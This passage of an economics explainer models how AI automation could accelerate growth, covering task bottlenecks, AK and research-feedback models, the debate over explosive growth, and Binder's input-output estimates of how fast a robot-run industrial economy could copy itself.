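4. The average is therefore (1 − *b*) × (1/(1 − *b*))^*ρ*. Raising it to the power 1/*ρ* gives

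*Y* = (1 − *b*)^(−1/(1−*σ*))

| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity near 0 | Elasticity 1/3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 20 | 89 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |

With 95 percent of tasks automated, each remaining task gets 20 times as many workers. If the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, output rises only 20-fold. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, people can also replace some of the scarce human work with the now-free output of automated tasks, which multiplies total output by another 20.

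There is no ceiling if the elasticity is above 1, so its value matters a great deal, but nobody knows it well. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible US range of 0.45 to 0.87, but this is for substitution between capital and labour rather than between tasks. According to Korinek and colleagues, estimates for tasks range from below 1 to above it.

### What the machines cost

The formula assumes unlimited free machines. We can see how much this assumption matters if we measure machines by the number of workers each could replace and keep the share of automated tasks at 95 percent.

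| Machine workers per person | Output, elasticity near 0 | Output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 20 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 294 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 400 |

While machines are scarce, people still do some of the tasks that machines could do, and each added machine has the same effect as one more worker. Everyone moves to the remaining tasks only when there are more than 19 machines per person. The low ceiling can then be reached immediately, but the high one takes thousands of machines per person.

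Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of a machine worker at about $15,000. They divided an estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10¹⁵ operations a second, by the speed a dollar's worth of chips provided in 2023. At that price, a hundred machines for each of the 165 million US workers would cost about $250 trillion, not counting robots. That is three and a half times the value of the US capital stock. But hardware prices had been halving roughly every two and a half years.

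Trammell and Korinek's (2023) review of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, estimates that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. This capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, it would match the US workforce in size in three and a half years if the chips were used for nothing else.

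The formula also leaves out land, raw materials and the time people need to retrain. Like the estimates based on task lists, it leaves out work that doesn't exist yet.

### Ordinary growth as automation

The ceiling is fixed only while the share of automated tasks is fixed. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which Trammell and Korinek present in simplified form, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, forever. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year makes output grow 2 percent a year, as long as there is enough capital to do the automated work. Rich countries are used to 2 percent growth, so a century of this automation could look just like normal growth.

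If AI raised the yearly fraction from 1 to 3 percent, growth would rise to about 6 percent and stay there. After fifty years, output would be 7.7 times what it would have been at the old pace.

The result is very different if machines take over a constant number of tasks each year instead of a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. Suppose they automate 1 percent of the original tasks every year, with the elasticity still at 0.5. Output grows by 2 percent in the first year, by 4 percent once half the tasks are automated, and by 23 percent as automation goes from 90 to 91 percent. Going from 98 to 99 percent quadruples it. The last bottlenecks are the most valuable to remove, so even a steady pace of automation can make growth accelerate sharply. The formula gives infinite output at 100 percent only because it assumes infinitely many machines.

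### When machines do all the production

Once machines can do every task, people no longer limit output. In the simplest case, which economists call an AK model, output is proportional to capital:

*Y* = *AK*

*A* is now the amount that a unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share *s* of output and loses a share *d* of its capital to wear each year, then output grows at the rate

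*g* = *sA* − *d*

Full automation leads to fast growth only if the machines that replace people produce a lot relative to what they cost. Korinek and colleagues put US capital at about 3.5 years of output, which makes *A*, the annual output per unit of capital, about 0.29. At that ratio, a fully automated economy that reinvested 20 percent of its output and lost 5 percent of its capital to depreciation each year would grow less than 1 percent a year.

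Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that, with their cheap machine workers and other capital, output would grow by more than 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth, if the economy reinvested at least 20 percent of output. That implies an *A* of about 1.5. This calculation ignores depreciation. With 30 percent depreciation, the economy would have to reinvest 40 percent. The result is also very sensitive to the estimate for the brain. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as they assumed, a machine worker costs ten times as much, and even reinvesting all output would barely reach the threshold at 2023 prices.

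In this model, growth rises once, when automation arrives, and then stays constant, with no ceiling and no singularity. After ten years of 30 percent annual growth, output is about 11 times what it would have been at 2 percent, so the transformation has a size of 11.

Automation can still raise growth greatly when a resource such as land is fixed. Trammell and Korinek assume that natural resources, which receive at most about 5 percent of income today, keep a 5 percent share while automation raises capital's share from 33 to 95 percent. Long-run growth is then the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that cannot be accumulated. With technical progress of 1 percent a year, automation raises long-run growth from 1.5 to 20 percent a year. Without any technical progress, output would eventually stop growing.

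It also matters which goods the machines can make. They might be able to build more machines while consumer services still need people. If capital grew by 30 percent a year and had a weight of 0.4 in producing consumer goods, consumption would grow by 12 percent a year. If consumer services needed people and machines in fixed proportions, consumption would hardly grow at all, even with the same growth in capital.

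### Acceleration without a singularity

If the machines also improve, *A* rises and growth accelerates. Suppose output starts out growing at a continuous rate of 30 percent, depreciation is small, and *A* rises by 1 percent a year. After ten years the growth rate is about 33 percent, and output is 23 times its starting level, compared with 20 times if *A* had stayed constant. Growth accelerates forever in this model, but over a decade the acceleration accounts for only a small part of the increase in output.

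Growth can be faster than exponential without output ever becoming infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) criticises modellers' usual assumption that growth follows the same form of equation as the hyperbolas fitted to world output. Under that assumption, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. But if the yearly increase in *A* is proportional to *A* × log *A*, for example, *A* grows faster than any exponential and is still finite at every date.

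Ord also considers how long each turn of the feedback loop takes, such as the time an AI system needs to develop its successor. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, there is no singularity, however large each improvement is. In an economy, the loop includes building chip factories and power stations, which makes such a minimum very likely. But a two-year loop could still multiply output many times within a few decades.

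### When machines do the research

The most dramatic results come from models in which AI also produces new technology. Trammell and Korinek use a standard equation for the growth rate of technology *A* (now a measure of how productive workers are):

growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

*R* is the amount of research. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and *β* is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. Economists can estimate the ratio *λ*/*β* more easily than either number alone. Across the whole US economy it is about one third, so after each 1 percent improvement in technology, it takes 3 percent more research to keep up the same pace of progress.

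If AI does the research but people still produce the goods, a 1 percent improvement in technology makes the economy about 1 percent larger, which pays for about 1 percent more research. This is not enough to sustain the initial burst of growth, so growth slows again. In the long run, population growth of 1 percent a year would support technical progress of 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.33 percent.

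The burst could still affect the size of the transformation. Using nearly the same estimate, Korinek and colleagues calculate that a lasting 1 percent increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by 0.35 percent. Ten times as much research would multiply the stock by about 2.2, and a thousand times as much would multiply it by about 11. These gains take decades to build up. Trammell and Korinek also note that faster research would probably speed up the automation of production.

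If machines do both production and research, the feedback is much stronger. When capital has an exponent of *α* in production, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises output and capital by 1/(1 − *α*) percent. With an exponent of 0.4, roughly capital's share today, the increase is 1.7 percent, which is less than the 3 percent that research needs to keep technology improving at the same rate. With an exponent of 0.95, the increase is 20 percent, and growth accelerates towards a singularity until something outside the model stops it. Growth starts to accelerate this way when the exponent exceeds about two thirds, which matches Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of 0.68.

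Tom Davidson and colleagues have worked out the conditions for explosive growth when AI improves AI. In their 2026 model, as Ord describes it, better software lets the same chips run more virtual researchers, who then improve the software further. With a fixed number of chips, this runs away if *λ* is greater than *β*. The estimates differ by field:

| Where researchers estimated it | *λ*/*β* |
|---|---|
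| Whole economy | 1/3 |
| Whole economy, allowing for less able people becoming researchers | 3/5 |
| AI software | above 1 |
| Semiconductors | about 5 |

The estimates in the last two rows make an explosion in AI efficiency look plausible. But they are based on the assumption that all of a field's progress comes from its own researchers, when some of it came from advances elsewhere. Progress may also depend on data from real economic activity, or on experiments that researchers have to run one after another. And a surge in AI efficiency would not necessarily produce a surge in output, which still depends on whatever tasks remain scarce.

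### The dispute over explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu tentatively estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They considered nine objections and judged most of them unlikely to prevent it. The objections bear more on how suddenly output would rise than on how much.

Charles Jones and Chris Tonetti emphasise weak links, the tasks that improve least and so hold back the rest. Korinek and colleagues report that Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity even lower than 0.5. A lower elasticity keeps output looking normal for longer as automation proceeds. But with 95 percent of tasks automated, output could rise twentyfold even at an elasticity of zero. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that partial automation could therefore cause explosive growth if it came quickly. At an elasticity of one third, automating 90 percent of tasks raises output 32-fold,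 and growth would exceed 30 percent a year if this took less than 13 years. They consider this their weakest argument, because the supply of machines is limited and automation could take much longer.

Pascual Restrepo argues that output in a fully automated economy would rise in proportion to computing power. This is the AK model with computers as the capital, so it implies no ceiling and no singularity unless computing power itself has one. Such an economy's growth rate can't be inferred from the ten-month doubling of Nvidia's chips, which comes to about 130 percent a year. All spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of US GDP, and a sector that small can grow quickly by taking resources from the rest of the economy. Once computing made up most of the economy, it could grow only as fast as it could reproduce itself.

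Other inputs could also become scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that people have built on only 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Even if land use had to grow in proportion to output, output could grow 30 percent a year for 16 years before habitable land ran out, though this assumes that every farm and forest could be built on. They also estimate a roughly 40 percent chance that growth will meet another bottleneck before it accelerates tenfold, because it has accelerated about thirtyfold since farming began and met one new bottleneck, population. They lower this figure after looking at particular resources, but an estimate based on one past event is weak evidence either way.

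Automation might take a long time, perhaps because robots for varied physical work prove very hard to build. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years, which would mean growth of 12 percent a year. They think the transition is unlikely to take more than 30 or 40 years. They argue that AI capable of full automation would need at most about 10 billion times as much training computation as AI that first affects the economy noticeably, and that better chips and software would close this gap. The same rise over 30 to 40 years would require growth of 26 to 36 percent a year, so the dispute is about whether output reaches the same level two or three times faster.

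Governments could restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu compare this with England's attempts between the 1780s and the 1840s to ban the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament eventually repealed them. But keeping AI out of a country's own hospitals or courts is easier than keeping a technology from foreigners, as those laws tried to do. A delay of a few decades would make the change much smaller at any given date.

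People might also have to supervise AI systems they cannot trust. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as a limit on the share of tasks machines can take over. If people had to keep 25 percent of tasks and the elasticity were one third, output could rise at most eightfold. They accept that this could plausibly prevent explosive growth, although they think both numbers are pessimistic. An eightfold rise would still be far larger than what Acemoglu or Goldman Sachs forecast.

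A subtler objection is that doubling the number of human workers also doubles the number of consumers, whereas the extra output from AI workers would have to be consumed by the same number of people. Finding more things for each person to want may be harder than supplying more people with the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that the rich already consume many times the average without needing new technology. This is persuasive for a tenfold rise in consumption per person, but less so for a ten-thousandfold rise, where new kinds of goods would have to absorb most of the spending and might slow measured GDP growth.

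### Scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They present three scenarios, without attaching probabilities to them. In these scenarios AI affects only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, so they do not assume full automation. The scenarios stop at 2030, largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

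| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
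| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |

In the substantial scenario, Hulten's formula gives a total factor productivity gain of about 3 percent. GDP rises much more because automation moves work from people, whose number is fixed, to machines, which companies can build. The capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than it would be without AI.

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the effects of AI depend heavily on how readily investors supply more capital when returns rise. In the extreme scenario, the gain in GDP is 21 percent if capital responds weakly and 43 percent if investors supply any amount at the usual return. The average wage is 9 percent lower than without AI in the first case and 30 percent higher in the second. The speed at which cognitive workers' wages adjust has a large effect on unemployment but a smaller one on GDP, with gains ranging from 29 to 37 percent.

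These checks change the result by a factor of about two, while the scenarios differ by a factor of twenty. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the assumptions about what AI can do and how widely people use it, which the researchers chose rather than estimated. They also asked 10,980 US adults for their expectations and fed the answers into the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, though opinions varied widely.

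In Korinek and colleagues' model, faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. They assume that research spending stays the same share of GDP as without AI, that new ideas take decades to have their full effect, and that better research doesn't make AI itself more capable. They acknowledge that these assumptions rule out a singularity and probably make their estimate of the research effect too low.

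The output gains in these scenarios are also far below the maximum. The cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of US workers. If AI did all of that work in unlimited amounts and everyone moved to the remaining jobs, output would rise 2.7-fold with an elasticity of substitution near zero and about sevenfold with an elasticity of 0.5.

### Very large changes without a jump

AI Impacts defines a substantial discontinuity as a jump that puts output at least ten years ahead of its trend. After years of 2 percent growth, output would have to rise by about 24 percent in a single year to reach that threshold. The extreme scenario for 2030 falls short, because one year of 15.4 percent growth puts output less than seven years ahead. Several of the larger changes could also stay below the threshold. The table assumes that growth would otherwise be 2 percent a year and that the gains arrive evenly.

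| Case | Size | Years taken | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over 3% of remaining tasks a year instead of 1% | 7.7 | 50 | 6% |
| AI does all cognitive work, elasticity 0.5 | 7 | 20 | 12% |
| AI does 95% of tasks, elasticity near 0 | 20 | 40 | 10% |
| Output rises 10,000-fold | 2,050 | 80 | 12% |

An AK economy growing at 30 percent a year would pass the threshold if growth jumped from 2 percent overnight, but not if it climbed gradually over several decades. The equation doesn't determine which would happen, since economists usually treat the arrival of automation as an input.

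Trammell and Korinek describe one way full automation could arrive without any breakthrough. Suppose a robot that can do any job already exists but costs $1 million a year to run, while a worker earns $60,000. If wages rise by 2 percent a year and the robot's cost stays the same, companies will start to use robots after about 140 years, or sooner if the cost falls.

Gains are even from year to year, however, only if machines take over a roughly constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If they instead took over the same number of tasks every year, the change in the table's third row would still reach a size of 20 after 40 years, but growth in the final year would be about 50 percent, equal to 20 years of progress at the old rate.

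## How fast automated production could copy itself

In the AK model, the growth of a fully automated economy depends on how much a unit of capital produces in a year. One way to estimate this is to divide national output by the national capital stock. A more detailed method uses how long each machine takes to make, what goes into it and how fast it wears out.

Take a machine that can make a complete copy of itself in 18 months. A hundred of them make about 67 new machines a year. If 7 percent of the stock wears out each year, seven of those only replace old ones, which leaves 60 to enlarge the stock. The growth rate is

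*g* = 1/1.5 − 0.07 ≈ 0.60 a year

and the doubling time is 0.693/0.60, or about 1.2 years. This is a continuous rate. New machines start copying themselves at once, so after a year the stock is 82 percent larger rather than 60 percent.

The 0.60 is the machine's self-reproduction rate, the fastest steady growth possible when all net output goes into making more machines. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in a 1937 German paper (published in English in 1945) how to find it for an economy with many products.

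### Machines that need energy

A second product changes the result. Suppose that machines never wear out, but making them takes energy, and supplying energy takes machines:

- A factory that makes one machine a year needs 0.5 machines of capital and 0.2 units of energy a year.
- A power plant that supplies one unit of energy a year needs 2 machines of capital.

If producing energy took no machines, 50 machines could make 100 new ones a year. The growth rate would be 2.0, and the stock would double every four months. But making 100 machines takes 20 units of energy, which requires another 40 machines in power plants. It therefore takes 90 machines to make 100 a year, so the growth rate is 100/90, or about 1.1, and the stock doubles every seven and a half months.

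The economy reaches this rate only if it keeps five machines in factories for every four in power plants. If a larger share are in power plants, some of the energy goes unused, and if a smaller share are, some factories stand idle.

For any number of products, let *x* be the list of what each sector produces in a year. In steady growth, with nothing left over for consumers, output has three uses:

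*x* = *Mx* + *Dx* + *gKx*

*M* is a table of the materials each sector uses up per unit of output, *K* is a table of the capital it needs, and *D* is a table of the capital that wears out each year. The self-reproduction rate is the largest growth rate *g* at which every sector's output covers the materials used up, the replacement of worn-out capital, and the new capital needed for growth. Finding it is an eigenvalue problem, which is standard in matrix algebra, and the solution also gives the mix of sectors that achieves this rate.

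A sector's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce as much of the sector's output as was used to build it. In the example, a power plant that supplies one unit of energy a year contains two machines, which took 0.4 units of energy to make. The plant produces that much in 0.4 years, so energy cannot grow faster than 1/0.4, or 2.5 a year. The same calculation for machines gives the familiar limit of 2.0. The economy grows more slowly than either limit because it has to expand both sectors together.

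### Leontief's tables

Applying the equation to a real country requires data on what every industry buys and what equipment it owns. The economist Wassily Leontief began compiling such data into input-output tables in the 1930s. As Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to work out how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The Census Bureau still asks businesses every five years what they buy, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables, the latest of which cover 2017.

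Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), combined these tables with von Neumann's method in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026). He used 398 sectors and added official figures for each industry's equipment and buildings and how fast they wear out. He also included roads, water systems and public power plants, which private industry relies on but does not own. He assumed that machines do all the work and that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017.

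Binder estimates a self-reproduction rate of 0.61 a year if robots and computers cost nothing, and 0.56 once their cost is included. At 0.56, output doubles in 1.2 years. These figures assume that factories keep their present hours, although many run only one shift. If every plant ran around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, pausing only for maintenance, the same equipment would produce more and the rate would be 0.79.

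In an economy that grows this fast, construction makes up 20 percent of output, up from 5 percent today, and machinery makes up 17 percent, up from 1 percent. Restaurants and hospitals disappear except where production depends on them. The rate therefore describes an industrial core that uses all its output to expand. Today's economy could not grow this fast even with free robots, because it makes too little machinery and metal.

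The change of mix also helps explain why the rate is so much higher than national totals suggest. If capital is worth 3.5 years of output and depreciates by 5 percent a year, the AK formula gives a growth rate of only 0.24 a year, even if the economy reinvests everything. Binder's economy leaves out whatever does not help it expand. He also counts only about $34 trillion of equipment, structures and public works as capital, roughly half of what a ratio of 3.5 years implies.

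Other rich countries give similar results. Using coarser tables with 45 sectors, Binder found free-labour rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with 0.54 in the United States. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits earned elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, where the data on capital look wrong. The doubling time of about a year is therefore not peculiar to American industry, though all these countries use broadly similar methods.

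In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year with current physical technology and abundant AI labour. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Binder published the series on the forum LessWrong, so it has not been peer reviewed by a journal. He used AI models in all aspects of the project and relied on them heavily to write the appendices, which contain the data methods and resource estimates. In May 2026 he revised the robot and computing figures, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

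### What robots and computers add

Binder assumes a humanoid robot body that costs $30,000. Such robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but manufacturers make very few of them, and the parts resemble those of a car. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock at a task worth $30 an hour produces about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he uses the estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a human brain, and he applies it to both the robot's "brain" and all office work. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and performs about 30 times that many operations a second. People work only about a quarter of the hours in a year, so one server running around the clock can replace about 130 workers, at about $3,300 each.

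At these prices, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent of the growing economy's output and data centres 0.5 percent. Most of the capital is ordinary buildings and machinery, so making robots free would raise the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61.

In Binder's table, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. This contradicts his claim that such an increase would not affect the growth rate significantly. Growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards, but after several years output would be far lower than it would have been without the increase.

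The estimate of the brain's computing power could also be wrong by much more than a factor of ten, since the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker took a thousand times as much computing, the hardware would cost over $3 million per worker and take nearly 50 years to pay for itself by saving a $70,000 salary. Binder concedes that such costs could slow growth considerably, but expects them to fall quickly. He may well be right, since the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast, but he is relying on better technology, which the calculation otherwise leaves out.

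### Ore, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would use up the best mineral deposits, and poorer ones need more equipment for each tonne of metal. Copper is the main concern among the common metals. Mined ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining roughly as much copper as has been mined in all of history.

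Binder estimates that this would raise the capital needed per tonne of copper by 40 percent, and that an economy ten times as large would raise it 3.3-fold. By then the ore would be close to the grade of about 0.1 percent copper, below which the atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals and take perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and both aluminium and iron are abundant. Since metal mining is also a small part of the economy, its growing difficulty lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02.

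Oil is harder to replace. Of the 3.1 trillion barrels recoverable with current technology, about 1.5 trillion remain. Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels went into building the capital that exists today. Building as much again would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels, including the fuel burned along the way. An economy that used oil as today's does would therefore run short after its capital had doubled but before it had quadrupled. Gas would last longer, and coal longer still, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

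An economy that avoided fossil fuels would have to run on electricity from other sources, which need more capital to produce the same energy. The table shows the growth rate if a single source supplied the entire grid at projected 2030 costs. The rates assume emergency hours and account for the cost of robots and computers.

| Energy supply | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
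| Fossil fuels, oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Four hours of batteries cannot keep a solar grid running through the night, let alone a cloudy week. A reader of the series pointed this out, and Binder agreed. The solar rate is therefore probably too high, unless the economy also builds another source of power.

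### Waiting for factories

This section has so far left out the months that steel and concrete lie unused on a building site before a factory starts producing. This delay costs little at ordinary interest rates, but in an economy that doubles every year, resources left idle for a year could otherwise have doubled.

The effect is easy to see with the machine that copies itself in 18 months, ignoring wear. If each copy also has to wait for a time *T* before it can start work, the growth rate satisfies

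*g* = (1/1.5) × *e*^(−*gT*)

With no wait, *g* is 0.67. It falls to 0.52 with a six-month wait and to 0.34 with a two-year wait. A long wait also reduces the benefit of faster machines. If the machine could copy itself in nine months instead of 18, *g* would double to 1.33 with no wait, but would rise only from 0.34 to 0.50 with a two-year wait.

Binder assumes that equipment waits one month on average and buildings wait six months. Builders add materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and a six-month wait corresponds to a project that takes a year. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If buildings waited two years instead of six months, the growth rate at emergency hours would fall from about 0.66 to 0.48, before accounting for depletion.

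The next table adds the obstacles one after another. The last row allows for people consuming part of the output.

| Included so far | Present hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing capital and materials, free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel extraction twice as capital-intensive | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
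| Waiting times | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of 9 to 14 months before consumption. He intends the third row to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, but its figure of 0.70 at emergency hours is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 he calculates for solar and nuclear grids. If the economy gave up fossil fuels without better technology, its growth rate would be below 0.5 once waiting times were included. His article for general readers does say electrification would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

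### What people consume

An economy that reinvests half its net output grows about half as fast as one that reinvests all of it. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half, which matches his rates when depletion and waiting times are left out. With both included, at emergency hours, the doubling time would be a little over two years.

To estimate how much a society would choose to reinvest, Binder uses a standard formula in which

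growth rate = (*r* − *ρ*) / *η*

Here *r* is the self-reproduction rate, *ρ* measures impatience, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Most estimates of *η* are between 1 and 2. If impatience is small, people reinvest nearly everything when *η* is 1 and about half when it is 2. But the formula describes a single planner who decides for everyone, and the estimates of *η* come from economies where returns are a few percent a year instead of 60.

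Some readers doubted that growth like this would have any purpose, since somebody has to want the products. Binder answers that competition would give countries a reason to grow. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, at a self-reproduction rate of 0.8 the first produces more than twice as much as the second after two years. This is a good reason to expect rivals, particularly military ones, to invest heavily, but a weaker reason to expect it of an owner who faces no rival.

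To grow by 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, the economy would have to reinvest roughly half of its net output, or somewhat more if factories kept their present hours. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. But new factories have little value today because nobody is available to staff them, so we can infer little from current saving about how much owners would reinvest once robots could do the work.

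### Production methods that suit robots

Today's production methods are designed for workers who are expensive and have to be present in person. Later in the series, Binder asked how fast the economy could grow if producers changed these methods but used only technology that exists or once existed.

The safest change is to stop building things that only people need. A mine without people doesn't need offices, a payroll department or lorries with cabs. With emergency hours and waiting times cut to the shortest that builders and manufacturers have already demonstrated, this change raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

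Factories could also become cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years makes sense when output grows by 2 percent a year. When output doubles every year, that machine becomes a negligible part of the capital stock early in its working life, so a cheaper one that lasts five years might serve better. Together with better management and more use of cheap robot labour, this raises the rate to about 1.3. The evidence for this is much weaker. The upper estimate relies on an AI model's estimates of how far each type of equipment could be cut back, which no measurements support.

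Older production methods could copy themselves even faster. The rate at which American industry could reproduce itself with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machines. This greatly raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed per unit of output. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment was a poor choice at 2017 wages, but it might be the better choice when robots do the work at about 8 percent of a human wage.

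Binder allowed a choice of methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 in the 97 sectors whose products were similar enough to compare. With the other changes, this brought the rate to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He did not include the effects of depletion on these methods, and the electricity problem would presumably lower these rates too.

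### Energy as the tightest constraint

When Binder calculated payback times for individual sectors, energy had the longest. In an economy that runs on solar power, electricity generation takes 1.6 years to pay back the electricity that went into building it, while machine-tool makers take only a month to replace their own tools. The power sector alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the whole economy manages 0.48. With fossil fuels it manages 1.15, and free energy would raise that to about 1.5. (These figures already leave out the offices and other capital that only people need.)

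Most of the energy used to make a solar panel goes into making it last 25 years outdoors. Binder therefore designed a system that has to last only one year, with solar cells on a thin plastic film that robots unroll over the ground. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, it would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. After including the energy needed to build the factories and the time each step takes, he estimated that the energy supply could double in 16 days. Other versions of the design had doubling times of 9 to 23 days, or up to about a month if materials spent longer in transit.

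These figures are a limit for energy production, and the rest of the economy could well be slower. The design also depends on perovskite solar cells, which companies do not yet make at scale, and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but vehicles, robots and chips might not, because they need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing. A limit for a chip factory is also much harder to calculate from basic physics than a limit for a sheet of plastic.

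### Whether machines can do all the work

The self-reproduction rate measures how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work of production, but it isn't evidence that they will. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, since such jobs already involve spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. People have handled radioactive material by remote control since the 1940s, which shows that a machine can do skilled physical work when a competent operator controls it. Binder also says that current AI is not close to this level and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

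The argument is reasonable for a robot arm in a factory, but less so for repairs in a cramped basement or an old mine, where touch and improvisation matter and mistakes are expensive. On the other hand, the calculation only requires machines that can do everything in construction, mining, manufacturing and power generation, and any services those industries buy, rather than robots that can replace nurses or lawyers.

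Binder expects that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This is the low ceiling in the earlier bottleneck table, and it assumes that people can retrain and move quickly enough. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that ceiling in a little over four years. He thinks machines would probably have taken over the last tasks by then, but the tasks left at that point are likely to be the hardest to automate.

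Grilo (2026), who reposted an interview with Binder as *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks the analyses show that such an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems right for the calculation itself. Binder instead concludes from it that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen. The two views are compatible, since in both the outcome depends on how much work machines can take over.

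### Whether dollars can stand for physical recipes

The growth equation needs amounts of steel, electricity and machines, but the dollar figures in the input-output tables can give the same growth rate. In the two-product example, if a machine costs $10 and a unit of energy costs $1, each dollar of machine output needs 50 cents of capital and 2 cents of energy, and each dollar of energy needs $20 of capital. The growth rate is 1/(0.5 + 0.02 × 20), which is still 1.1. Changing the prices changes entries in the table but not the rate, so the calculation avoids the trouble with apples and brass as long as each sector makes one uniform product.

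Real sectors make many different products. A dollar of "electronic components" can buy thousands of simple parts or a small fraction of an advanced AI chip, which come from very different factories, and the table records only an average. The 398 sectors are also less detailed than they look, because official figures on capital cover only about 70 industries, so Binder had to give each sector the capital needs of the larger group it belongs to. For the United States, the coarse international tables give a rate of 0.54, compared with 0.61 from the detailed tables, so combining sectors lowers the rate by about a tenth in this case. But this comparison is little help in estimating the effect of combining products that even the detailed tables group together.

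Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, so the tables represent imported goods by the corresponding American industry, even where it makes few of them or makes a different kind. A recipe based on averages also may not hold at fifty times the scale, although larger factories could just as easily make production cheaper.

### Whether chip production can keep up

These weaknesses could matter most for semiconductors. One reader suggested that chips could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. The industry is exceptionally complex, its equipment takes a long time to order and build, and it isn't clear that spending far more money would speed this up enough. A chip shortage might appear only after several doublings. Another reader replied that the problem may be limited to the most advanced chips, which require a special form of lithography, and that manufacturers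 could expand production of older types much more easily.

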